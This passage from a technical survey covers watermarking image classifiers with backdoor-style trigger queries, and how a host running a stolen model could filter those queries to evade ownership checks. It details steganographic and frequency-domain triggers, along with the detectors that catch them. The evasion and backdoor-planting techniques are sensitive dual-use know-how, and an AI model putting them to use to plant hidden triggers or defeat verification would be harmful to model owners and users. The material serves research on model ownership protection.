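The digit images are greyscale, so the experiment left out coloured logos there.

On CIFAR-10, each rule caught many queries that the other missed. Reconstruction error caught only 9% of the grey hearts, while the divergence caught 97%. For red hearts, reconstruction error caught 98% and the divergence 18%. The divergence is also poor at detecting adversarial examples, because their expected label is the correct one and cleaning the picture need not change it. On CIFAR-10 it caught 20% of them, while reconstruction error caught them all.

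The 27% for unrelated images is surprising, because a handwritten 1 looks nothing like a photograph of a frog. The likely reason is that the digit is a very simple picture, and reconstruction error depends on how hard an image is to compress as well as on how unfamiliar it is. An autoencoder that can reconstruct fur and foliage can easily reconstruct a pale stroke on a black background, even if it was not trained on digits. The reconstructed image still shows a digit, so the model's answer does not change, and the divergence rule caught none of these queries.

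Another of Namba and Sakuma's measurements supports this explanation. When they passed every digit query through the autoencoder, the CIFAR-10 model still gave the expected answer each time. Their filter labels the redrawn version of a flagged query, so the match rate would have stayed at 100%. Random labels for the flagged 27% would have reduced the rate only to about 76%.

The results for traffic signs are weak for a different reason. When the autoencoder redrew the images that carried a red heart, the model's answer changed in 72% of cases, yet the divergence rule flagged only 1% of them. The rule's threshold must have been very high. It was set so that 5% of ordinary signs exceed it, so the autoencoder must have distorted at least one ordinary sign in twenty enough to change the model's answer just as drastically. The autoencoder had fewer than 2,000 signs to train on, compared with 5,000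 photographs for CIFAR-10. A bold symbol is also less out of place on a traffic sign than on a photograph of a ship.

Flagging an image when either rule flags it also increases false positives. The combined false positive rate is 5% + 5% minus the share of ordinary images that both rules flag. It is 5% if the rules always agree, 9.75% if they are independent, and 10% if they never flag the same image. The 10% detection rate for red hearts on traffic signs may therefore be no better than the rate for signs without hearts.

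Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10, for example from 91.5% to 89.1% for the model marked with the grey "test" logo. For the same logo, it fell from 97.0% to 93.0% on traffic signs and from 67.6% to 63.8% on CIFAR-100. Giving random labels to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 customers would have lowered accuracy by about eight points, so redrawing suspect images does much less damage to the host's service. Namba and Sakuma considered a loss of up to ten points tolerable, which seems high for a service that has to keep its customers. A host can raise the thresholds to flag fewer customers' images, but it will then miss more verification queries.

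### Traces in the frequency spectrum

Breaking an image down into frequencies can reveal some patterns that are too faint to see. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness across the whole picture to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, computes the strength of each wave. In natural photographs, the average strength falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, because colours mostly change gradually and sharp edges are rare.

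Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that existing triggers disturb this pattern at high frequencies. A small patch has hard borders, and a sudden jump in brightness requires high-frequency waves. A large emblem or a second photograph laid faintly over the first makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Invisible perturbations calculated to fool a network are fine-grained noise. Because the transform is linear, adding a pattern to a photograph adds the pattern's spectrum to the photograph's, even if the eye can't see the pattern.

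Zeng and colleagues trained their detector without any real triggers. They altered clean images with random white or coloured blocks, noise, shadows and faint overlays, and trained a network to distinguish the spectra of clean and altered images. They tested it on triggers that were not in the training data, using CIFAR-10, traffic signs and photographs of faces. The average detection rate was 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 90.5% of images with a small white square, whereas one trained on raw pixels caught 1.38%.

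Half of each test set was clean, so the false-positive rate is 1 + d − 2a, where a is the published accuracy and d the published detection rate. This is about 2.3% for CIFAR-10, 1.4% for most of the tests on faces and 12% for traffic signs, which are again the difficult case.

The detector also needs training on inputs like those the host normally receives. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs, it caught at least 96% of every kind of trigger, but by the same calculation it flagged 63% of the ordinary signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones reduced the false-positive rate to about 17% in most tests, but the detection rate for blended images dropped to 46%. A host could take the clean signs from its customers' uploads.

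An owner can avoid high frequencies by using a smooth trigger. Zeng and colleagues computed one by removing the high-frequency part of the pattern at every step of its construction. A network trained to respond to this trigger did so 97.25% of the time, and its ordinary accuracy was 84.54%, about a point below an unmarked network's. When they trained the detector on images with this trigger, it classified 82.49% of a balanced set correctly. Training it on simpler smoothed patches worked less well, because it then recognised those patches but not other smooth patterns.

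Zeng and colleagues built their detector to protect users from malicious backdoors, such as a sticker that makes a car's vision system misread a stop sign. An honest host may run a similar filter, especially if it obtained its model from someone else. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes methods that remove possible triggers from images before they reach a hosted model, including one that slows the service more than a thousandfold. A host that removes a verifier's logos may therefore be protecting its customers rather than evading a test, but the verifier loses its evidence either way.

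### How much the detector has to know

Whether a filter works at all can depend on related examples. In *BlockDoor*, Puah, Ngo and colleagues (2024) built a program that sits between the customer and a stolen CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained the program with a third of the original training data. The trigger queries were photographs from CIFAR-100, which are the same small size but show other things, such as fish and flowers. These photographs are much closer to ordinary inputs than abstract art is.

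To train the filter, Puah and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images as examples of ordinary inputs and a mixture of other datasets as examples of suspicious ones. The match rate fell from 100% to 12% when the mixture included CIFAR-100, but only to 83% when it didn't. The accuracy customers would get on ordinary inputs dropped from 85.94% to 79.83% with CIFAR-100 in the mixture and to 77.88% without it.

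This filter returns a random label for each flagged image, so its error rates can be calculated from these figures. With related examples, it caught about 98% of the verification queries and wrongly flagged about 8% of ordinary photographs. Without them, it caught about 19% and wrongly flagged about 11%, which is not much better than flagging images at random. If an unrelated model matches 10% of the time, a verifier needs eight queries to meet the standard of proof used earlier when the match rate is 83%, but more than 5,000 when it is 12%.

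Adversarial examples were easier to block, because the method for making them was public and the host could produce its own. Puah and colleagues trained a detector on such images and used an autoencoder to repair the ones it flagged. The match rate fell from 100% to 12%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.87% to 84.75%.

Ordinary photographs with random labels were the hardest to block without losing accuracy, because nothing in the picture distinguishes them from normal queries. The host had to work out the correct label with a second, weaker classifier. This reduced the match rate to between 2% and 7%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary queries by 14 to 21 percentage points, which would remove much of the benefit of stealing a good model.

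### Recent tests with general anomaly detectors

Newer watermarking papers often report that detectors miss their queries, and the choice of detector explains much of this. The queries in *DeepTracer* are collages. The CIFAR-10 version combines an aeroplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, each shrunk to a quarter of the picture, and labels the result "frog". Yang and colleagues tested these queries with two general-purpose methods for finding unusual data. Local Outlier Factor compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Isolation Forest measures how quickly random cuts separate a point from the rest.

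| Dataset | Detector | Collages flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Local Outlier Factor | 37.12% | 0.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Isolation Forest | 6.55% | 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local Outlier Factor | 17.14% | 0.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Isolation Forest | 0.02% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local Outlier Factor | 15.87% | 0.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Isolation Forest | 0.01% | 0.64% |

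With the best of these filters, the match rate was still 66.47%, far more than a verifier needs. These false-positive rates are much lower than the 5% to 10% that Namba and Sakuma allowed, so we can't directly compare the two studies' detection rates. A host willing to flag more customers would catch more collages with Local Outlier Factor, though perhaps not with Isolation Forest, which flagged ordinary CIFAR photographs far more often than collages.

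A person would notice the collages at once, and a purpose-built filter probably would too, because their seams are always in the same places. A host that knew the method could make thousands of random collages and train a classifier on them, much as Hitaj and Mancini did with abstract art. *DeepTracer* includes adaptive tests in which the host knows the collage pattern, but the host uses this knowledge only to retrain the stolen model or to guess which classes the owner combined, not to build a filter. The low detection rates are therefore only weak evidence that collages are hard to filter.

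Owners still have a reason to use such queries, because in one comparison they survived copying better than the queries that would have been hardest for a filter to find. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several watermarks after a thief had trained an imitation of a CIFAR-10 model on the original's answers. The imitation still gave the expected label for collages of two pictures between 58% and 97% of the time, depending on how the thief made the copy. It did so 11% to 18% of the time for photographs with a hidden logo, and 11% to 14% for unaltered photographs with random labels, little more than the 10% expected from guessing.

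## Hiding a secret signal inside an ordinary image

An owner can make queries less conspicuous by slightly altering ordinary photographs. The owner gives each altered photograph a secret label and trains the model to respond to the alteration. The alteration has to be strong enough for the model to learn and faint enough for a filter to miss.

### The lowest bits of each pixel

A colour image stores three numbers between 0 and 255 for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. In binary, each number has eight digits. Changing the last digit, the least significant bit, changes the number by only one, for example from 142 (10001110) to 143 (10001111). Nobody can see the difference, so these bits can carry hidden text. The sender turns each character into eight bits and writes them over the last bits of successive colour values.

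*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) used this method to plant malicious backdoors, but an owner could mark a model in the same way. The hidden text was "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 500 characters or 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the text filled the lowest bit of every value and continued into the second-lowest bits.

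They trained networks to label pictures of one class as another whenever the text was present. On three pairs of traffic-sign classes, this worked for 92.6% to 98.9% of the pictures. When they changed the training labels without embedding any text, the rate was at most about 2%, so the networks had learned to read the hidden bits.

A longer text is easier to learn. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images marked, the network needed 300 passes over the data to learn a text of 200 characters, but only 11 for 600 characters. A longer text also changes more of the image. A hidden bit matches the bit it replaces about half the time, so 200 characters change roughly 800 of the 3,072 colour values, and 600 characters change roughly 2,000.

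People cannot see the traces, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that software can detect them, and their method depends on this. Earlier research had shown that neural networks can recognise pictures with text hidden in their lowest bits, which suggested that a classifier could learn to respond to such pictures.

A host could find these particular queries without a neural network. The standard eight-bit code for an English letter starts with 0, so every eighth hidden bit is 0, whereas about half of those bits would be 1 in a typical photograph. Encrypting the text would remove this pattern, but every query would still have the same 3,072 last bits. In two unrelated photographs only about half of the last bits match, so a host that compared two of the queries would notice immediately.

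### An encoder that hides a logo

Li and Zhang avoided a fixed pattern by training a neural network to design the alteration. Their blind watermark of 2019 uses three networks: an encoder that makes the queries, a discriminator that tries to spot them, and the classifier that the owner wants to protect. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner takes 1% of the training images, which is 500 for CIFAR-10, and assigns each a random label.
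2. The encoder receives one of these photographs and the owner's logo at the same size. It processes them separately, combines the results, and produces a new picture that looks like the photograph but depends on both.
3. The discriminator, a small network with layers of 64 and 32 units, receives original and encoded pictures and estimates the probability that each is an original.
4. The classifier trains on batches of 100 ordinary images with their correct labels and 20 encoded images with their assigned labels.

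The three networks take turns to improve over 100 passes through the data. Each update adjusts the encoder to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from what the owner wants. Let x be the photograph, e the encoded picture, D(e) the discriminator's estimate that e is an original, and p(e) the probability that the classifier gives to the assigned label. The loss, averaged over a batch, is

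3·(x − e)² + 5·(1 − SSIM(x, e))² + 0.1·(−ln D(e)) + 0.01·(−ln p(e)).

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small regions and equals 1 if they are identical. Li and Zhang found the four weights by trying combinations. Raising each one has a different effect:

- **Pixel error (3):** the encoded picture's colours move closer to the original's, which leaves a fainter signal for the classifier to learn.
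- **Structural similarity (5):** the encoder preserves edges and textures more faithfully, so it has to hide the signal in changes that leave them intact.
- **Fooling the discriminator (0.1):** the encoder works harder to remove whatever the discriminator has learned to recognise, even if this makes the label harder to obtain.
- **Obtaining the label (0.01):** the encoder strengthens whatever makes the classifier give the assigned label, which makes the match rate higher and the query easier to detect.

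The terms are on different scales, so their weights do not rank them by importance. When the discriminator can only guess, D(e) is 0.5 and the third term contributes 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. If a typical colour value changes by 4 levels out of 255, the pixel term contributes less than 0.001.

In practice, this training only teaches the encoder to fool a small discriminator, although Li and Zhang present it as a way to minimise the KL divergence between encoded and original images. A better detector might still tell the two apart.

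### How well the hidden logo worked

Li and Zhang tested the method on 15 networks, three for the handwritten digits of MNIST and twelve for CIFAR-10. Most marked networks gave the expected label for more than 90% of the queries, and the best did so for all of them. Unmarked networks did so for 9% to 13%, about what guessing would produce. Marking reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about 0.66 percentage points on average and by 0.14 points in the best case.

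The host then received a tenth of the training images and an equal number of example queries. A detector with three fully connected layers reached an AUC of 0.5, and one built on the feature-extracting layers of ResNet-18, an image network, reached 0.65. Against earlier kinds of query, the same two designs scored above 0.94 and about 0.98.

A later, stronger test detected the blind-watermark queries much more often. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, used detectors trained only on ordinary images. On balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%, the detectors correctly classified 94.75% of images for MNIST, 89.40% for CIFAR-10, 87.10% for CIFAR-100, 85.59% for traffic signs and 79.35% for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lee and colleagues attribute the earlier result to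 a naive detector. That three-layer detector was indeed the same kind of network as the discriminator that the encoder was trained to fool.

If false positives were negligible, the CIFAR-10 result would mean that the filter catches 79% of the queries. A model with a match rate of 0.95 would then give the expected answer about 28% of the time, and the owner would need about 86 queries instead of five to meet the same standard of proof. If the host avoided its model's own answer on flagged queries, the owner would need about 225. The watermark would still work as long as the host judged each query separately.

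A detector with an AUC of 0.65 can still expose verification queries if the host averages its scores over many images from the same customer. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with equal spread for ordinary images and images that carry a signal. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector catches only 14% of single verification queries. Averaging the scores of 20 images raises this to 79% of verification sets, and averaging 100 catches nearly all of them.

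*ComMark*, the 2025 paper that compared how watermarks survive copying, also rebuilt the blind watermark. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues obtained a match rate of 99.8%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.79% to 87.70%. The watermark typically changed a colour value by about 4 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and about 16 on CIFAR-100, which is nearly as much as stamping a word across the picture. An owner therefore can't assume that an encoder that hides its logo well in one set of photographs will do so in another.

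One advantage of this method over hiding text in the lowest bits is that the encoder alters each photograph differently, according to its texture and complexity, so the queries share no obvious pattern. Training also starts from random values, so separate runs can produce different signals. When Li and Zhang trained the same encoder and classifier five times, queries from one run mostly failed on the classifiers from the others, although in one pairing 68% still matched. A host that trains its own encoder to get examples for a filter may therefore learn to recognise the wrong signal.

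### Does the model itself give the query away?

One argument holds that no hidden signal can be safe from a host that has the model:

1. For its answer to count as evidence, the model must respond differently to a marked photograph and to the same photograph without the mark.
2. Some of the numbers computed inside the network must therefore differ between the two.
3. The host has the network and can read all those numbers.
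4. The host can therefore recognise marked photographs.

The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) similarly warns that trigger images activate noticeably different neurons from ordinary images, and that a host can use this to evade verification. This was true of the abstract images in *DeepTracer*.

The first three statements are correct, but the fourth does not follow. The second compares a marked photograph with its original, which the host never sees. The host has to compare it with other people's photographs, which differ from one another in many ways. If the model classifies a marked photograph of a cat as a truck, its internal score for "truck" is high, but that score is also high for the photographs of real trucks that customers upload.

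The labels determine how much the model's response reveals to the host. If every query has the same secret label, a host that knows this label can catch nearly all the queries by flagging every image that receives it. With ten equally common classes, this also flags about 10% of ordinary images, all in one class, and the customers who sent them would soon complain. With a hundred classes, it flags only 1% of ordinary images. Random labels, like those of Li and Zhang, prevent this because they spread the queries' answers over the classes much as ordinary answers are spread.

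Some signals also activate parts of the network unusually strongly. In a second method, Li and colleagues choose the neuron that contributes most to the target label, then adjust random noise until it activates that neuron about ten times as strongly, while keeping the noise faint. With this noise added, more than 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures received the target label. A host that had recorded each neuron's normal range might notice the unusual activation without seeing the original picture.

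Even without the original image, the host can compare the model's answers before and after cleaning the upload, as Namba and Sakuma's filter does. JPEG compression could replace their autoencoder. An experiment in *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis* (Liu, Wu and Zhang, 2022) shows how well this could work against the paper's own queries. JPEG compression at quality 60 reduced the match rate of a CIFAR-10 network from 97% to 35%, so the network's answer changed for at least 62% of the queries. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.3% to 83.8%, so the answer changed for at least 7.5% of them. When the owner had included compressed images in the training data, the match rate fell only to 71%, so this filter would have been much weaker.

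Lee and colleagues checked whether an image resembled others that the model gives the same label, so they did not need an original. A marked image of a cat that the model labels a truck does not look much like a truck, however well the owner has hidden the signal.

Another experiment tested whether a host could locate the model's response to a hidden logo. The host knew the method and made its own imitation queries. It compared the network's activity for ordinary and imitation images, then removed the connections that differed most. The real queries still had match rates of 91% to 99% on four of the five datasets. On TinyImageNet the rate fell to 0.3%, compared with 80.8% after ordinary pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Having the weights did not make the signal easy to find, although the attack changed only the network's fully connected layers, and a more thorough search might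 have succeeded more often.

Theoretical results are also mixed. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. A defender must then recognise the trigger when it arrives. For a watermark, the owner is the attacker and the host is the defender.

The defender can succeed efficiently if the function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Intuitively, a host that can learn the task can train a clean substitute and flag every input on which the two models disagree. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of reasonable size, because they can be scrambled so thoroughly that even someone with the complete program cannot work out which input is special.

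This refutes the argument as a general principle, but it does not show that a trained image network can keep its trigger secret, because ordinary training does not scramble a network in this way. The game's trigger is also a random input, whereas the image network must recognise the same signal in hundreds of different photographs.

### Choosing frequencies to which the model is sensitive

An owner can make a signal fainter by placing it where the model responds most strongly. Suppose the owner adds a wave of strength a at one frequency. Among ordinary images, the strength of that frequency varies normally with standard deviation σ, and the model's response to the added wave is g·a, where g is its sensitivity. The KL divergence between marked and ordinary images is then a²/(2σ²). To obtain a fixed response R, the owner needs a = R/g, so the divergence is

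R²/(2g²σ²).

The best frequencies are therefore those where g·σ is largest, because the model is sensitive to them and ordinary images already vary a lot there. In photographs, σ is largest at low frequencies. Spreading the signal evenly over m similar, independent frequencies divides the total divergence by m, because each wave can be m times weaker. If one wave adds a divergence of 0.5 nats, 25 waves with the same total effect add 0.02 nats.

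Liu, Wu and Zhang choose frequencies by experiment. They first train an unmarked network. For each frequency, they add a wave to validation images and record how often the network makes a mistake. They keep the frequencies where the error rate is at least 65% and divide them into two groups by error rate and frequency. The group with the lower frequencies carries the signal, and a secret key sets the strength of each wave.

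With 500 queries for training, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a match rate of 99%, and its ordinary accuracy fell only from 93.96% to 93.88%. The typical change to a colour value was again about 4 levels out of 255. Using the higher-frequency group made the change slightly smaller but lowered the match rate to 97% and ordinary accuracy to 92.72%.

These queries have two weaknesses that the paper does not test. Every query carries the same waves, so a host that averages many queries can make the pattern stand out as the photographs blur together. Zeng and colleagues' detector can find smooth triggers, which suggests that avoiding high frequencies is not enough to hide the pattern.

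The label is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues give all the queries a new class that no ordinary image belongs to, so their ten-class network has eleven possible answers. The host needs to check only the network's answer, not the image, and can replace the eleventh answer with one of the other ten whenever it appears. This would catch 99% of the queries and hardly any customers' images. The owner can use an existing label instead, but on CIFAR-100 this reduced another network's accuracy on ordinary images from 67.34% to 64.12%.

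### Compression as the signal

*ComMark* also uses frequencies, but removes detail instead of adding waves. Yang and colleagues divide an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and calculate the strength F of each frequency in a block. They then round it to the nearest multiple of a step Q:

F′ = round(F/Q) × Q.

This is the central operation in JPEG compression. The steps come from the standard JPEG table, and at the chosen quality setting of 90, each is a fifth of the table's value. The steps are larger for fine detail, so much of it disappears. The owner compresses 10% of the training images and gives them all the same secret label. An extra term in the training loss makes the network represent these images much like genuine members of that class, which may leave less for the host to find in the network's last layers.

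On CIFAR-10, the match rate was 100%, and colour values typically changed by about 2 levels, half as much as with the blind watermark. The signal also survived most processing. Yang and colleagues trained with blurred, cropped and otherwise altered images, and the match rate stayed at 98.8% after blurring and 88.6% after WebP compression. A filter that processes an image and checks whether the answer changes would therefore miss most of the queries. On an imitation that a thief had trained on the model's answers, 85% to 99% of the queries still matched.

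Some of the other copying results are less convincing. On traffic signs, every imitation matched on at least 98.5% of the queries but labelled only 4% to 30% of ordinary signs correctly. A useless network that gave every picture the secret label would match on 100%.

*ComMark* reports that two general anomaly detectors flagged none of its queries. The detectors also flagged no abstract art, but they flagged 8% to 21% of ordinary images, so the test shows almost nothing about concealment. A host that knew the method could look for its traces directly by dividing each upload into the same blocks and checking whether the strengths fall on multiples of the known steps.

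This check would fail if customers also uploaded JPEG files at the same quality and the model's own input size, because their pictures would have the same traces. The model would probably give those pictures the secret label too, so the owner needs such files to be common enough to hide the queries but rare enough that few customers get wrong labels. Many services shrink large photographs before classifying them. This breaks up the JPEG blocks and may prevent the wrong labels, but customers' pictures then no longer hide the owner's queries.

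### Weak signals and many queries

The owner can also accept a weak response and look for it statistically. *Dataset ownership verification with invisible backdoors* (2025) applies this idea to the related problem of how the owner of a set of images can tell whether someone has trained a model on them. The study found that existing defences usually detect invisible signals that nearly always produce the target label, but not signals that rarely do.

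Its verifier sends the model each image twice, once with the mark and once without. It records the probabilities that the model gives to all the labels for each version and subtracts one list from the other. A second network, trained on such differences, decides whether the model has learned the mark. A small shift in probability can therefore be evidence even if the model's top answer never changes. This method succeeded 94.61% of the time on average across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and TinyImageNet.

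The method works only if the service reveals its probabilities. The pairs also give the host the unmarked originals, which it otherwise lacks. A host that searches its traffic for nearly identical images could find each pair and subtract one image from the other to recover the signal. The verifier would have to send the two images in a way that keeps the host from connecting them.

If the service returns only labels, the verifier can still count matches. Suppose a signal with a divergence of 0.02 nats per query raises the match rate from the 10% of an innocent model to 30%, and halving the signal's strength halves the increase. Under the same standard of proof as before, the numbers are:

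| Match rate | Queries needed | Divergence per query (nats) | Divergence of the whole set (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 71 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 250 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 | 920 | 0.00125 | 1.1 |

Halving the signal's strength divides the divergence per query by four, but the verifier then needs about four times as many queries. The total divergence therefore hardly falls, and it levels off at about 1 nat however weak the signal becomes. A weak signal protects the verifier from a host that judges each image separately, but not from one that can tell which images belong together.

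Choosing better frequencies, by contrast, reduces the divergence for the same response, so it helps against both kinds of host. A verifier can combine the two approaches by choosing frequencies the model is sensitive to, then making the signal as weak as its supply of queries allows.

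## Using unaltered inputs and keeping the secret in the labels

An owner can also leave the photograph unaltered and keep only the expected answer secret, so the image contains no pattern for a filter to find. The model only has to learn to label one particular photograph of a dog as a cat. Namba and Sakuma proposed this method, which they call label change, after their filter had caught many of the queries then in use.

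### Thirty ordinary images with wrong labels

The owner picks 30 training images at random and gives each a random incorrect label. The model trains on them with the rest of the data and still labels other dogs correctly. The host receives the query images without labels, so Namba and Sakuma call these queries "perfectly indistinguishable" from training samples. The total variation distance between the query images and ordinary inputs is zero, as long as customers upload pictures like those in the training data.

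The method's weakness is that a network easily loses an isolated wrong label. No general rule would classify just one picture of a dog as a cat, so the network has to overfit, adjusting many weights slightly to fit that picture. In Namba and Sakuma's preliminary experiments, pruning or retraining erased such labels immediately. Pruning removes the smallest weights, and retraining on correctly labelled pictures moves the network's answer back towards the one it gives for similar dogs.

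Their remedy is exponential weighting. Let θᵢ be one of the weights in a layer and T a constant. The layer computes its output with

θᵢ′ = θᵢ · exp(T|θᵢ|) / maxⱼ exp(T|θⱼ|)

in place of θᵢ. The largest weight keeps its value and the others shrink, the smallest by the largest factor. With T = 2, the value they used, and a largest weight of 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.18 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.017. The effect depends on the scale of the weights. If the largest weight in a layer is only 0.2, even the smallest ones lose just a third of their value.

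The owner first trains the model normally, then adds the weighting to every layer and continues training on the ordinary images and the 30 relabelled ones. Small weights now have little influence on the model's output, so the network has to store the exceptions in large weights, which pruning leaves in place.

To test this, Namba and Sakuma pruned up to 90% of the weights and retrained the network for ten passes. They chose the pruning rate that hurt the watermark most while keeping the loss of ordinary accuracy under 10%. As a second attack, they used their autoencoder filter. They measured the chance that a marked model matches more queries than an unmarked one. This is also an AUC, but it compares models instead of inputs. With 20 queries, the AUC was 1 on all four datasets under both attacks, which none of the older kinds of query achieved. With five queries, the worst result was about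 0.85, for a pruned traffic-sign model. Before any attack, ordinary accuracy stayed within a point of an unmarked model's.

A copy can score 1 even after losing most of the secret labels. If the unmarked model never gives a secret label, the score for a match rate r over n queries is 1 − ½(1 − r)ⁿ. The 0.85 therefore corresponds to a match rate of only about 21%, and the same rate gives 0.996 with 20 queries. If an innocent model matches 1% of the time, the owner could still use the 30 queries to identify this pruned copy about nine times in ten, while falsely accusing at most one innocent model in a thousand.

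Later tests of related watermarks gave mixed results. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested one that reinforces its wrong labels by also training the model on adversarially altered versions of each query. After pruning and retraining, its match rate was 91% on CIFAR-100 but 53% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and 10% on CIFAR-10. When a thief instead trained an imitation on the model's answers, the match rate was 52% on CIFAR-100, 33% on Imagenette and 79% on CIFAR-10.

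Another of their experiments shows how a wrong label can survive copying. They relabelled unaltered images from one class as another and trained a model on them after every ordinary batch. Imitations of this model gave the secret labels at a very high rate, but the model had also begun to mislabel other images in the class. An imitation usually doesn't see the queries, so it can learn the secret labels only from the model's mistakes on similar images. In the extreme case, the model mislabelled the whole class, which reduced overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only about 1%. When they repeated the relabelled images less often, the model's accuracy on the class recovered, and imitations gave the secret labels much less often.

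### Labels computed from the images

Li, Wang and Zhu proposed the inverse-backdoor scheme in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network* (2023). It starts from natural training images and derives the wrong labels from them, so that a judge can check the labels. Many earlier schemes start from the owner's key and generate artificial images by a public procedure, which a host can also run to train a filter.

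It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code or find two inputs with the same code. The owner proceeds as follows, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data:

1. Choose a key K and N training images, where N is a power of two, and hash each image to get its code cₙ.
2. Give the first image the label L(K‖c₁), where L is a function that turns data into a class.
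3. Compute a link b₂ = h(K‖c₁) with the hash function h, and give the second image the label L(b₂‖c₂).
4. Continue the chain with bₙ = h(bₙ₋₁‖cₙ₋₁) and the label L(bₙ‖cₙ).
5. Hash the image codes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single code remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last code is its root.
6. Record the key and the root on a public ledger that stamps them with the time, and train the model on the labels.

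A toy version with four images and a key of 42 shows the arithmetic. Let h(a‖b) be the last two digits of 3a + 7b, which is far too simple to be secure, and let L(a‖b) be the last digit of a + b. In the usual numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes, 3 is a cat, 4 is a deer and 9 is a truck.

| Image | Code | Key or link | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 17 | 42 | 42 + 17 = 59, so 9: truck |
| Dog | 58 | 3·42 + 7·17 = 245, so 45 | 45 + 58 = 103, so 3: cat |
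| Frog | 93 | 3·45 + 7·58 = 541, so 41 | 41 + 93 = 134, so 4: deer |
| Truck | 25 | 3·41 + 7·93 = 774, so 74 | 74 + 25 = 99, so 9: truck |

For the tree, h(17‖58) is 57 and h(93‖25) is 54, so the root is h(57‖54) = 49. The owner records 42 and 49. In a dispute, the owner submits the four images, and the judge recomputes the root and the labels before querying the suspected model. If the owner had since replaced the dog with an image whose code is 60, the root would be 91 and the claim would fail.

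The truck's label happens to be correct, so any good classifier would match it and this query proves nothing. With ten classes, one image in ten gets its correct label by chance, on average. Four images are also too few, because an innocent model that matches each label with probability 0.1 would match at least two of them about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of a false claim falls exponentially with N if the required match rate is above 1/L, where L is now the number of classes. With 100 images and a required match rate of one half, that chance is below 10⁻²². Relabelling 100 training images instead of 25 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92.64% to 92.49%.

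They also argue that the host cannot recognise the chain until the last image has arrived. This is true of the root, but a host that can read the key on the ledger could recognise the chain sooner from the labels. It could treat each new image as the possible start of a chain, compute the labels that should follow, and compare them with its model's answers. Ordinary images would produce five matches in a row only about once in 100,000 tries, so after five matches the host could recognise the test and change the remaining answers. The owner can prevent this by sending the images in a different order or publishing only a cryptographic commitment to the key.

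### Wrong answers that a thief copies

An owner who sells access to a model can plant wrong labels in the data a thief collects to imitate it. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) does this by returning wrong answers to a small share of each client's own queries, so a client who trains a model on the answers also trains it on the wrong ones.

For each image, the service computes a keyed hash, a 256-bit number that nobody can predict without the owner's key. It reads the first half of the hash as a fraction between 0 and 1 and returns a wrong answer if that fraction is below a chosen rate. The second half determines how it shuffles the probabilities among the most likely labels. The same image always gets the same answer, whichever client sends it, so a thief gains nothing by sending an image twice or comparing answers across accounts. The owner registers a commitment to each client's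 wrong answers and can later use it to show whose queries produced a stolen copy of the model.

Honest clients get wrong answers at the same rate as thieves, so the rate has to be low. Szyller and colleagues required the chance of a false accusation to be below 2⁻⁶⁴, even after a search through the lists of a million clients. Meeting that limit takes 109 planted labels for a ten-class task and 27 for a 256-class task, if a copy is allowed to get up to half of them wrong. To plant 109 labels among a thief's 100,000 queries, the service has to answer about one query in 900 wrongly, which reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model from 94.7% to 94.6%. In six simulated thefts, the copies returned between 71% and 100% of the planted labels.

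A client could look for the wrong answers by sending slightly altered copies of each image, since changing one pixel changes the hash. To prevent this, DAWN can hash a coarse summary of the model's internal features instead of the pixels. In a test on handwritten digits, at least about 85% of the wrong answers stayed consistent when the changes were small.

When the owner later tests the copy, the host has an unusual advantage because it chose these images itself and may have kept them. Looking up an exact match took at most 44 milliseconds. To prevent an exact match, the owner can add noise to the images. With a moderate amount, all six copies still gave more than half of the planted labels. Comparing a noisy image with 100,000 stored photographs took more than seven seconds, which Szyller and colleagues consider too slow for a working service. However, they timed only exhaustive searches,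 and an index that groups similar images would be faster. A filter could also look for the noise itself.

A thief can remove the labels by training a second copy on the answers of the first. When Szyller and colleagues did this using different images, the match rate fell to between 3% and 18%. Continuing to train the first copy on such answers reduced it to between 4% and 23%. Accuracy fell by less than four percentage points when the thief had plenty of natural images, but by up to 22 points when the thief had few images.

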